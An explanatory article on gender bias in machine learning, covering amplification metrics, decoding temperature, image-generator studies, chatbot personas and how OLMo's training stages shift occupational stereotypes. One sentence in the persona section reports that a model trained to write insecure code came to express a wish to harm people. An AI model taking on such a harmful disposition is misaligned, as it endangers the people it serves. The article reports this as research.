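# Gender bias in machine learning systems and chatbot personas

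## What do gender bias, amplification and persona mean?

Gender bias in machine learning is a systematic difference in how a system treats, describes or represents people according to gender. Researchers look for it in software that labels photographs, translates text, sorts job applications or holds conversations. Chatbots widened the subject because they answer as characters, with a manner and apparent opinions, and people can perceive a gender in a character even when nobody chose one.

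The older half of the subject concerns what a system has learned about men and women. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to report who is doing what in a photograph. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the photographs it learned from, but only 16% of the cooks it reported in new ones. The newer half concerns the character a chatbot presents. When the AI researcher Daniel Paleka asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to draw itself as a human, in manga style, as a comic book and as a tarot card, it drew the same person each time, whom Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Sees Itself as a Smiling Brown-Haired White Man* describes as a generic white man with glasses. Later image generators have a default person too. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) collected 3,200 pictures that models from Google and OpenAI drew from neutral prompts such as "a human being", and more than 96%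 of the people in them were classified as white.

### From examples to a chatbot

A machine learning model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it an example, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. After millions of steps, the model can handle new cases because the numbers reflect whatever regularities the examples contain. If most photographs labelled "nurse" show women, the model will treat a woman's face as evidence for the label "nurse", just as it treats a uniform. The training data, meaning the text, images or labelled examples a model learns from, therefore determines many of the model's associations.

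A language model is a model of this kind that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Franziska Sofia Hafner's *Do language models have an issue with gender?* explains that the text a model draws on to continue a phrase like "women are…" includes feminist blogs and corporate diversity statements, but also men's-rights threads and celebrity tabloids. A model that predicts such text well must assign some probability to the sexist continuations found in it. Hafner describes this as the method working normally rather than malfunctioning.

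Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not yet reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three steps, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines.

- Example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model learns from pairs of a request and a good response, again by predicting the next token, and picks up the habit of following instructions.
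- Preference training. The examples are now pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and training makes the chosen kind more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate "reward model" to score answers. A newer one, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.
- Training on checkable tasks (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A fixed rule, such as a test of whether a sum is correct, takes the place of the reward model and decides which answers earn a reward.

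Most companies do not publish enough for outsiders to follow these steps in a real product. An exception is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much smaller rounds on selected material and then the three steps above. For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

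Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns in pre-training to imitate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in text. Developers then lay out text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's lines. Post-training refines this one character's traits, humour, preferences and beliefs. The theory accounts for some odd results. For instance, training a model to write insecure computer code also led it to express a wish to harm people, and the model seems to have taken on the sort of character who would write such code. By the same reasoning, training on example answers written in a certain professional manner might also give the Assistant other traits of the people who usually write that way, including their gender. Marks and colleagues did not test this extrapolation. They are also unsure how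 complete the theory is, and Anthropic says in a shorter account of the same work, also titled *The persona selection model*, that longer post-training may make future models less like characters.

Developers can also train the character deliberately. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* quotes an account of one method used at Anthropic, in which staff list the traits they want. The model then generates questions relevant to each trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait.

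The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a set of standing instructions that an operator, the company or person who deploys the chatbot, can put before every conversation. It may give the chatbot a name, a job, a tone or a gender, and changing a line of it changes the character immediately without altering the model's weights. The default persona is the character that appears when neither the operator nor the user has asked for one.

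### Bias and harm

Researchers have used the word "bias" loosely. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software. They found that papers on the same task often used the word to mean different things, and that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. Calling a system biased in the everyday sense is a moral judgement, and they wanted researchers to state that judgement openly. Here, "gender bias" means the measured difference, whichever gender it favours, and whether that difference does harm is a separate question.

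Two kinds of harm recur in the literature. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a job, a loan or a service from members of a group. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, for example through a demeaning stereotype or by leaving the group out. One fault can cause both. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes language software that associates technical expertise with men. The association reinforces a stereotype about who can lead or do technical work, and if the software classifies female computer scientists as teachers, it can also drop them from a university's hiring pool.

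Researchers have tended to cite harms such as lost jobs as a reason to study bias, but then measure stereotypes. Of the 146 papers Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave this kind of harm, called allocative harm, as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A stereotyped association inside a model is weak evidence that anyone lost a job, because hiring software may never use that association in its decisions. Blodgett and colleagues conclude that representational harm, such as stereotyping, deserves study in its own right.

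A stereotype does not have to be insulting. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides the behaviours that cause representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and counts flattering generalisations as stereotypes. Its examples include benevolent sexism, which praises women as gentle or treats them as needing protection. A chatbot that described every woman as caring would be stereotyping, even though it would pass a test for hostile language. The paper also distinguishes a system's behaviour from its effects. In this account, the harm is that the output helps to entrench a social hierarchy, and counting words in the output is not enough by itself to establish this.

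### Three baselines

A difference can only be measured against a baseline. Suppose women are 30% of the people in an occupation called tide warden, and 20% of the tide wardens mentioned in the books and web pages a language model learned from. When asked for a thousand stories about a tide warden, the model makes the warden a woman in 10% of them.

The share of women in the model's stories about tide wardens is 40 percentage points below an even split, 20 points below the share in the actual workforce, and 10 points below the share in the training data. All three figures are correct. Of the 40-point gap, 20 points come from hiring in the labour market, 10 arose when people wrote about the occupation, and the model added only the last 10.

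Other models trained on the same data would produce different results. In the table, a minus sign means fewer women than the baseline and a plus sign means more.

| Women in the model's stories | Compared with equal shares (50%) | Compared with the workforce (30%) | Compared with the training data (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −40 points | −20 points | −10 points |
| 20% | −30 points | −10 points | 0 |
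| 30% | −20 points | 0 | +10 points |
| 50% | 0 | +20 points | +30 points |
| 60% | +10 points | +30 points | +40 points |

The model in the second row reproduces a bias, because it repeats the proportions in its training text. Only the model in the first row amplifies one, because it links men to the job more strongly than the text did. Its bias score toward men, which Zhao and colleagues define as the share of cases that involve a man, rises from 0.8 in the text to 0.9 in the output. Their test uses two baselines. Equal shares determine whether an activity leans toward one gender, and the training data determine whether the model has increased that lean. The model that writes 30% women matches reality but not its text. The one that writes 50% is fair by the standard of equal shares but over-represents women relative to both the text and reality, while the one that writes 60% over-represents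 women by all three standards.

Which column matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Somebody who asks what share of tide wardens are women should get the actual figure, 30%, while a publisher of careers leaflets for schools may reasonably want half the pictures to show women. Establishing amplification, however, requires the training data or a good estimate of it, and outsiders have neither for most commercial chatbots. If a study finds that a chatbot's stories are more lopsided than the workforce, it has found a bias, but that result alone doesn't show whether the model added to the bias in its training data or copied it.

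### Four meanings of a sexist persona

A persona is the character a chatbot presents: its name, voice, manner, opinions and apparent identity. People who call a persona sexist may be making any of four complaints, each of which needs different evidence.

One complaint is about how the chatbot sounds. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 American adults each held five three-minute chats with one of three language models, while a system prompt told the model how masculine or feminine to be. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. They rated each partner from 0, very masculine, to 6, very feminine. When the prompt explicitly asked for neutrality, the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint. Because of that instruction, the figure does not describe a default persona. What people hear also depends partly on their own assumptions.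 One participant rated a partner with a "very feminine" prompt as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. The same complaint applies to ChatGPT's self-portrait, but there it is about looks.

A chatbot may also make assumptions about its user. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) gave models phrases in the style of primary-school children and asked for the writer's age and gender. The only cues were stereotyped wording and behaviour. A chatbot that guessed a user's gender in this way could tailor its advice to that guess, even if the user had never mentioned their gender.

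A chatbot's character can also be sexist in the most literal sense, by expressing sexist opinions. It might agree that fathers make worse carers, or that women lack ambition, in a voice that nobody would identify as male or female, so these opinions can't be inferred from its tone.

The remaining complaint is about the role a company assigns. An operator who names the scheduling assistant Emma and the investment adviser James has made a decision about gender that requires no bias in the training data. Researchers call cues such as these names female-coded or male-coded, meaning that people read them as female or male. In earlier research that Fadaei and colleagues summarise, people associated female-coded systems with warmth and emotional sensitivity and preferred male-coded ones for technical work, so Emma and James would each confirm an expectation users already had.

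Gendered personas and gender bias can occur separately. A chatbot with a woman's name and a soothing voice can express egalitarian views, while one with no gender can treat every engineer who writes to it as a man. A drawing of ChatGPT as a man in glasses is therefore poor evidence of what it would say about equal pay.

### What binary measures leave out

Nearly all the figures in this field compare women with men. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language software. More than 93% treated gender as binary, and only 7% offered a definition that included transgender or non-binary people. Over half of that 7% did not use that definition in their analysis. Research on speech is similar. *Beyond the binary* (2024) reviewed 107 papers and found a binary definition in 86% and no definition of gender in 73.8%.

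The habit of treating gender as binary has practical causes. Zhao and colleagues used the existing labels on their photographs, which recorded gender "as perceived by annotators", and acknowledged that a system in real use would need a finer analysis. Fadaei and colleagues had 1,060 participants, of whom 15 were non-binary, three genderfluid and one agender, too few to compare statistically with the rest.

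A bias score that compares men and women counts only cases labeled as one or the other. If a model wrote a thousand stories containing five hundred men, five hundred women and nobody else, it would score as perfectly balanced, although Corvi and colleagues might well class the result as erasure. Researchers who have looked beyond these two labels have found problems that a male-female ratio would not show. Hafner reports on 16 language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. When asked to complete a sentence about a person who has testosterone, Llama and Mistral models often gave "nonbinary" or "genderqueer" a lower probability than random words such as "windshield". Across 110 terms for illnesses, the models associated transgender and gender-diverse identities more with mental conditions than with physical ones.

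## How can a model become more biased than its data?

With the cooking photographs, the model roughly halved men's share of the cooks, even though training pushes a model toward matching its examples. This happens partly because of how a model turns a probability into an answer. In some well-known results, the difference also comes partly from what researchers chose to compare.

### The first measurements

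Zhao and colleagues used two formulas. The bias score of an activity or object *o* toward a gender *g* is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

where c(o, g) is the number of cases in which the two occur together. A score of 0.5 means an even split. The second formula takes each activity, finds the gender toward which it leans in the training data, and asks how far the predictions lean the same way. Over N activities,

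mean amplification = (1/N) × Σ (score in predictions − score in training data)

Cooking contributes 0.17 because it leans toward women, whose share rose from 0.67 to 0.84. A negative contribution would mean the model had weakened the link.

The paper's abstract gives different numbers for cooking, a disparity of "over 33%" that grows to 68%, because it reports the gap between women's share and men's share. With women at 67% and men at 33%, the gap is 34 points. With women at 84% and men at 16%, it is 68 points. The first gap is close to men's share of the training pictures only by coincidence.

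The researchers tested two kinds of model. One named the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, using about 60,000 pictures from the imSitu collection. The other listed the objects and the gender of the person shown in pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The researchers took the gender labels for COCO from captions written by people.

| | Activities (imSitu) | Objects (COCO) |
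|---|---|---|
| Number of activities or objects | 212 | 66 |
| Share leaning toward men in the training data | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Mean amplification | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Mean amplification where the training score exceeds 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| Share that the model amplified | 45.75% | 65.67% |

On another set of test pictures, the two means were 0.042 and 0.040. Some individual activities changed much more than the average. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training pictures but 12% in the predictions. For tuning an instrument, their share rose from 88% to 100%.

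The last row of the table shows that the model amplified the bias in fewer than half of the activities. The mean was still positive because the increases were larger than the decreases. In these data, amplification was strongest where the pictures were already skewed toward one gender.

### Guessing the likelier answer

A model can amplify a bias even when it makes the best possible use of its evidence. In a hypothetical set of 100 cooking pictures, 66 show women and 34 show men. Half of each group is in plain view, and the model labels these 33 women and 17 men correctly. The other 50 pictures show only a back or a pair of hands and reveal nothing about gender. Since 33 of these 50 people are women, the model has correctly learned that a cook whose gender is unclear has a 66% chance of being a woman.

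If the model must give one answer per picture, "woman" is more likely to be correct for each unclear cook. It therefore labels all 50 unclear cooks as women, which makes 83 women in total and raises the bias score from 0.66 to 0.83. The 17-point increase comes from converting a 66% probability into a definite label, not from an exaggerated estimate of that probability.

The model could avoid this by guessing at random, calling an unclear cook a woman 66% of the time. The output would then contain about 66 women, as the data do. But random guesses would be right for only 55% of the unclear pictures, compared with 66% for always guessing "woman". The model would make about five more mistakes in the hundred, so training for accuracy favours the constant guess.

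Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a more general version. They assumed that the evidence for two classes follows two overlapping bell curves, and worked out how often the best possible classifier would choose the larger class. The answer depends only on the size of that class and the distance between the curves. If the curves are one standard deviation apart, their formula gives these results:

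| Larger class in the data | Larger class in the predictions | Added by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| 70% | 83% | 13 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

When the two classes are equally common, the mistakes in each direction cancel out. As the split becomes more uneven, the classifier more often predicts the larger class despite weak evidence for the smaller one. This increases amplification until the larger class is so common that its predicted share can't rise much further. This agrees with the finding that heavily skewed activities showed more amplification than the rest. Correcting this kind of amplification always lowers accuracy, because the classifier was already making the fewest possible mistakes.

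Leino and colleagues also found a second kind that is simply an error. When training examples are scarce, the usual training method gives too much weight to cues that are only slightly informative. If most of these weak cues point toward the same class, the model can predict that class too often, even when the two classes are equally common. Leino and colleagues removed such cues from a network that judged whether celebrities in photographs were "attractive", which eliminated 95% of the bias in its predictions without making it less accurate.

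The amplification on COCO seems to come largely from how the model's probabilities are converted into answers. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the original model had answered "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, though only 71.2% showed men. When they raised the confidence the model needed to answer "man" until the two percentages matched, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for reducing amplification had lowered it to 0.021.

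Language models usually escape the problem of the single best answer, because the software draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature changes the odds before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a sentence about a cook can continue only with "she", at 66%, or "he", at 34%. At temperature 1 the output repeats these proportions. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, and the share of "she" becomes

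0.66² / (0.66² + 0.34²) = 0.4356 / 0.5512 ≈ 0.79

At temperature 0.2, 96% of the cooks the model generates are women, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Raising the temperature to 2 brings the share down to 58%. The same model can therefore reproduce, amplify or reduce a bias depending on a setting that an operator may have chosen to make its answers more predictable.

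Image generators have comparable settings. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Its operator sets the number of steps, how much fresh noise to add along the way and how strictly to follow the prompt. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found that changing such settings could strengthen or weaken bias without retraining the models. They hypothesized that fresh noise leads to rarer kinds of picture, while strict adherence to the prompt pulls the result toward the average member of a category, who usually fits the stereotype.

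### Direction, combinations and hidden cues

The 2017 measure combined two different mistakes in one number. A model may wrongly predict a keyboard when a picture shows a man, or wrongly predict a man when it shows a keyboard. In the COCO predictions, men's share of the people shown with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two mistakes separately. Given a picture of a man, the model predicted a keyboard less often than it should have, in 0.20% of cases instead of 0.32%. Given a picture with a keyboard, it predicted a man in 78% of cases instead of 70%. The problem was in how the model recognized gender, so better keyboard detection would not have fixed it.

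Their measure, directional bias amplification, has one value for each route. For the route from gender to object, it compares

P(model reports the object | person's true gender) with P(object is present | person's true gender)

and for the route from object to gender it compares the model's gender answers with the true genders, given the object. It also changes the test for whether an object leans toward men. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the older measure treated ovens as male. But COCO contains about two and a half times as many men as women, and by that standard ovens go with women. When the model strengthened the link between women and ovens, the older measure recorded a reduction in bias of 0.10. The directional measure asks whether a pair occurs together more often than chance would produce, given how common each of them is.

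As a check, Wang and Russakovsky covered up the people in the photographs, so that a model could hardly let gender influence its choice of objects but had to guess gender from the objects. As expected, amplification from object to gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, while amplification from gender to object fell slightly below zero. They also warned that models trained in the same way from different random starting points can be equally accurate and still differ in amplification. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported results without error bars, so small differences between models in this literature are somewhat suspect.

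*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) shows that a model can amplify bias in combinations of labels, which a measure that looks at one label at a time will miss. In imSitu, most people unloading something are men, and so are most people indoors. But most people unloading something indoors are women, because the men tend to unload packages outside while the women unload laundry or dishes. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers added marks to the images. No single mark was associated with a group, but certain pairs of marks appeared with one group 80% of the time in the data. In the model's predictions, that share rose to 92% for one pair and 99% for another, while the single-label measures showed no amplification.

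Large changes can cancel out when they are averaged. If one link becomes stronger by 0.61 and another weaker by 0.60, the average is close to zero, though the model has changed both a great deal. In the same paper, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang therefore averaged the sizes of the changes and ignored their signs. A more recent network trained on COCO scored −0.006 on the 2017 measure, which would suggest that amplification had disappeared, but 0.145 on theirs.

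The second number also needs careful reading, because it counts a weakened stereotype the same way as a strengthened one. The researchers defend this choice because either can do harm. For example, a model that underreports women typing may erase them from office work. Random error also raises the number, since a rare combination will almost never have exactly the same gender ratio in two sets of pictures. A value of 0.145 therefore shows that the model departed from its data, but not that it became more stereotyped.

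If a dataset is balanced, so that exactly half of its cooks are women, the 2017 and 2021 measures always return zero because there is no bias in the labels to amplify. But the labels don't cover everything in a picture. In an example from *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024), most of the female cooks wear hairnets and most of the male cooks do not. A model may learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women, although cooking and gender look unrelated in the labels.

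The DPA measure, short for directional predictability amplification, replaces counting with prediction. For the route from activity to gender, the researchers train a small helper model to guess people's true gender from the true activity. Its success, D, is the bias in the data. A second helper guesses the gender that the main model reported, and its success, M, is the bias in the model. Then

DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

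which lies between −1 and 1. To keep ordinary mistakes from passing as bias, the researchers first add random errors to the true labels until these are as inaccurate as the model's answers. Dividing by the sum makes a new bias count for more than growth in an old one. A rise from 0 to 0.05 gives a DPA of 1, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03.

Tokas and colleagues tested DPA on a balanced selection of 6,156 COCO images, gradually covering up the people as Wang and Russakovsky had done. The model then relied on objects that were unlabelled in this selection, such as skis and ski poles, to predict gender. DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the 2017 and 2021 measures stayed at zero throughout.

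DPA gives a total for all activities, so a stronger link in one can hide a weaker link in another. It also treats unequal numbers as bias. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires 50 men and 25 women, both groups have a 25% chance. The directional measure shows no bias in these data, but DPA does, so DPA may understate how much bias a model adds. Tokas and colleagues recommend the older directional measure for such cases.

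### Model size, data and the difficulty of the task

Real photographs make it hard to find the causes of bias amplification, because nobody can change how strongly gender and cooking are correlated while holding everything else equal. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) used artificial groups instead. The researchers took standard collections of small images, randomly sorted the kinds of object into two classes, and inverted some of the images. The inverted images formed one group and the unchanged images the other. The researchers could then set exactly how often an inverted image belonged to the first class, and test whether a model trained to recognise the class relied on the inversion.

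The models did not amplify bias when group and class were unrelated, and they could not amplify it when the link was perfect because the bias was already at its maximum. Between these extremes, amplification generally grew with the strength of the link until the link was nearly perfect, much as the calculation for overlapping bell curves would suggest.

Amplification was high in small models, lower in medium ones and higher again in large ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model relies on whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a large model can learn both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to make more confident predictions. They also varied a penalty that keeps a model simple. Amplification was lowest when the penalty was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the highest accuracy.

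Once the training set was large enough, adding more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, apparently because the models learned accidental details instead of the bias. Models amplified the bias most early in training, when they could detect the inversion but could not yet recognise the objects.

The common thread in these results is that a model relies on group membership when that is the easiest way to reach an acceptable answer. Hall and colleagues tested this directly by blending two photographs into one, one showing the group and the other the class, and varying how visible each was. The models amplified the bias when the group was easier to see and weakened it when the class was easier to see.

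Photographs of people provide some support for this. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang found that the more space a person takes up in a COCO photograph, the more the person's gender distorts the model's choice of objects, with a correlation of 0.89. Gender is easier to recognise in a larger figure. But Hall and colleagues tested only artificial groups and two-way choices between images, and they say language models need separate study. Researchers also haven't agreed on the causes. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) begins by acknowledging that the mechanism is not fully clear, then describes mathematically how model size, penalties for complexity, unequal groups and wrong labels interact.

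### When captions and prompts differ

A classifier outputs the same kinds of label that its training data contains, so comparing the two is fairly simple. With a text-to-image generator, the comparison can go badly wrong. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used software to classify the gender of the faces in these pictures and in 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, then compared the results.

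Bias amplification here is the distance of women's share from 50% in the generated pictures, minus the same distance in the training pictures. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so amplification for engineers was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which seems to show clearly that the model exaggerated the bias in its training data.

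The captions, however, did not resemble the prompts. On average, 59.5% of them mentioned gender, most often when it was unexpected. Captions identified 68% of the female mechanics as female, but only 30% of the male mechanics as male. This alone can make a model appear to amplify bias. Suppose that 25 of 100 mechanics in a collection are women. Removing every picture whose caption mentions gender, at these rates, leaves 8 women and about 52 men, which lowers women's share to 13%. A model that learns from the remaining pictures what a plain "mechanic" looks like will draw few women, without having exaggerated anything. For engineers, women made up 10% of both the generated pictures and the training pictures whose captions gave no gender.

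The training captions and the prompts also differed in ways unrelated to gender words. Captions with the word "president" referred to the heads of companies, charities and sports teams, while the generator produced images of national leaders, often American ones, when given the word alone. So the researchers also selected the captions that were most similar to the prompts in wording and meaning. In a last test, they used the training captions as prompts.

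| Comparison | Mean amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 points |

About two-thirds of the original effect disappeared when the captions resembled the prompts. The 0.68 points in the fifth row somewhat overstate the case against amplification, because a caption like "female mechanic" specifies the gender, and the generator drew the specified gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 points in the last row are more informative, because those prompts left the gender open, and the figure is still statistically distinguishable from zero. So some amplification remains in the fairest comparison,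 at about a sixth of its original size.

The amount of amplification that remains depends on the prompt's wording. With similar captions and no gender words, it was 1.11 points for prompts asking for "the face of" a worker, which may be chance, and 8.72 points for those asking for "a portrait photo". Portraits of attorneys usually showed men, while photos of attorneys at work usually showed women. The researchers also excluded occupations that leaned toward one gender in training and the other in the output, so the averages cover only occupations that leaned the same way in both.

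Whatever the cause, somebody who types "engineer" still gets men in nine of every ten pictures, even though women made up a quarter of the engineers in the generator's training pictures. Most of the difference comes from the way people write captions, mentioning gender when it surprises them. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts that people use.

A larger study of the same source also found that the data account for most, if not all, of what such models learn about gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in one version of LAION, then counted how often women and men appeared together with particular words. A straight-line formula based on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that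 matches pictures with text. This is stronger evidence about where the bias comes from than about whether models amplify it, because a model that doubled every imbalance in its data would also follow a straight line.

### Amplification measured against the workforce

Contreras had no access to the training data of commercial image generators, so *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used labour statistics as the baseline. The study gave 13 models, from companies including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Runway, the same 75 prompts for a person at work, none of which mentioned gender. A third of the occupations were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third neither.

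| Occupations | Men in the US workforce | Men in the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

In male occupations, the models exceeded the workforce's gender imbalance by 12 points. In occupations with no strong stereotype, they drew men about two-thirds of the time. Contreras describes the bottom row as a shortage of men compared with the workforce, but the paper's own averages show slightly more men in the pictures than in the occupations, and the difference is too small to rule out chance. The evidence for exaggeration is therefore limited to male occupations, along with a general tendency to draw men.

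Contreras divided each model's distance from an even gender split by the US workforce's distance, separately for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, and averaged the two results. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 96% of its pictures for male-dominated occupations, which is 46 points from an even split. The workforce in those occupations is 31.1 points from even, so the model's skew was 48% larger. For female-dominated occupations its skew was about 40% larger, and its average of 43.8% was the highest of the 13 models. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 was on average 25.6% more skewed than the workforce. Two Amazon models were less skewed than the workforce, Titan Image Generator v2 by 14.3% and Nova Canvas by 58.5%.

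Gen-4 also had the lowest overall share of men, 46.7%. Its stereotyping was nearly perfect in both directions, so the two effects cancelled out in the total, and Gen-4 would have ranked among the fairest models in the test by a simple count of men and women.

Each score is based on about 25 pictures per type of occupation, so one picture changes a percentage by four points. Titan refused nine prompts, mostly for authority figures. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing software, and had four language models look up the labour statistics. The difference between Gen-4 and Nova Canvas is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact order of the models between them is unreliable.

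As with the tide wardens, a comparison with the workforce cannot show whether Gen-4 amplified its training data or copied them. Roos and colleagues point out that a developer needs to know which happened to decide whether to repair the model or the data. The comparison also tests the whole product, including anything a company adds after training. Contreras thinks Nova Canvas's low score most likely comes from such an addition, for instance software that rewrites prompts before the model receives them.

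The choice of baseline can even reverse a result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model called FitBERT fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about occupations, then compared the same answers with several baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", but only 0.037, barely distinguishable from zero, against English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text. It was −0.125 against US labour statistics, so by that standard the model had reduced the bias.

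## At which stage does a chatbot acquire or lose gender bias?

Researchers found gender stereotypes in language software years before chatbots became popular. Many programs of that time relied on word embeddings, which give each word a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined an embedding made from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Subtracting one vector from another gives a rough measure of how two words differ in meaning, so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. It completes "man is to king as woman is to…" with "queen" because

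man − woman ≈ king − queen

In the same embedding,

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

and the program therefore answers "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers mention gender when it is unexpected, as they do in photo captions. The embedding still placed "nurse" closer to "woman" because it draws on all the contexts in which the words appear, so it revealed the bias more easily than counting phrases would have.

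*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted a psychological test that measures unconscious associations by timing how quickly people pair words. It replaced reaction times with the similarity of word vectors learned from web pages, and reproduced every human bias it tested, from a harmless preference for flowers over insects to the association of gender with careers. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) cites an example from this work in which words such as "brother" and "father" were more closely related to science words than their female counterparts were.

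Ordinary text is enough to teach a program gender stereotypes. A chatbot also goes through post-training. To find out what bias this adds or removes, researchers need the training data and intermediate versions of the same model.

### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo 7B

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, along with its training data, a collection of about three trillion tokens called Dolma. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) began by analysing Dolma. They took 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words such as "she" and "father" in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

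The researchers then had three versions of the model write about the same occupations, producing more than three million texts. The first was the base model, which had only been pre-trained. The second had also been trained on example answers, and the third had gone through preference training as well. The researchers analyzed only the texts whose gendered words all referred to one gender.

Their stereotype score is the distance between women's share and an even split, averaged over all occupations:

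stereotype score = average of |women's share − 0.5|

The score runs from 0, when every occupation is evenly split, to 0.5, when each consists entirely of one gender. It doesn't depend on which gender is the majority, so an occupation with 25% women and one with 75% women both score 0.25.

| | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share since the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | |
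| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After preference training | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model amplified the gender bias in its training corpus, widening the split in a typical occupation from 75/25 to 85/15. Post-training brought the bias score back near its starting value, but the final model's pattern across occupations still differed from the corpus. Women's share in architecture and engineering rose from about 19% in the corpus to about 70% in the final model's texts. In healthcare support, it rose from about half to well over 80%, and in construction, only from 13% to about 25%.

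The right-hand column shows how much women's share changed. Thaler and colleagues call this a measure of amplification, but a positive number means more women, not stronger stereotypes. For example, women might be 80% of the nurses and 20% of the carpenters in a corpus, and a model might raise those shares to 95% and 35%. Women's share would rise by 15 points in both jobs, but the stereotype score would stay at 0.30 and the gap between the two jobs would stay at 60 points.

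The stereotype score can also mislead, because it can fall when a model adds women to most occupations without weakening the association between particular jobs and particular genders. If women are 10% of the carpenters and 30% of the architects in the corpus, and a model raises both shares by 30 points, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.10 because both jobs are closer to an even split. The share of women is still 20 points higher among architects than among carpenters. Most occupations in Dolma leaned toward men, so some of the drop from 0.35 to 0.21 probably came from adding women almost everywhere.

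The prompt's wording and the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token, explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This does not show that temperature is unimportant, because the study used only temperatures of 0.7 and 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises a 66% chance of "she" to about 72%, a small change compared with the differences between occupations.

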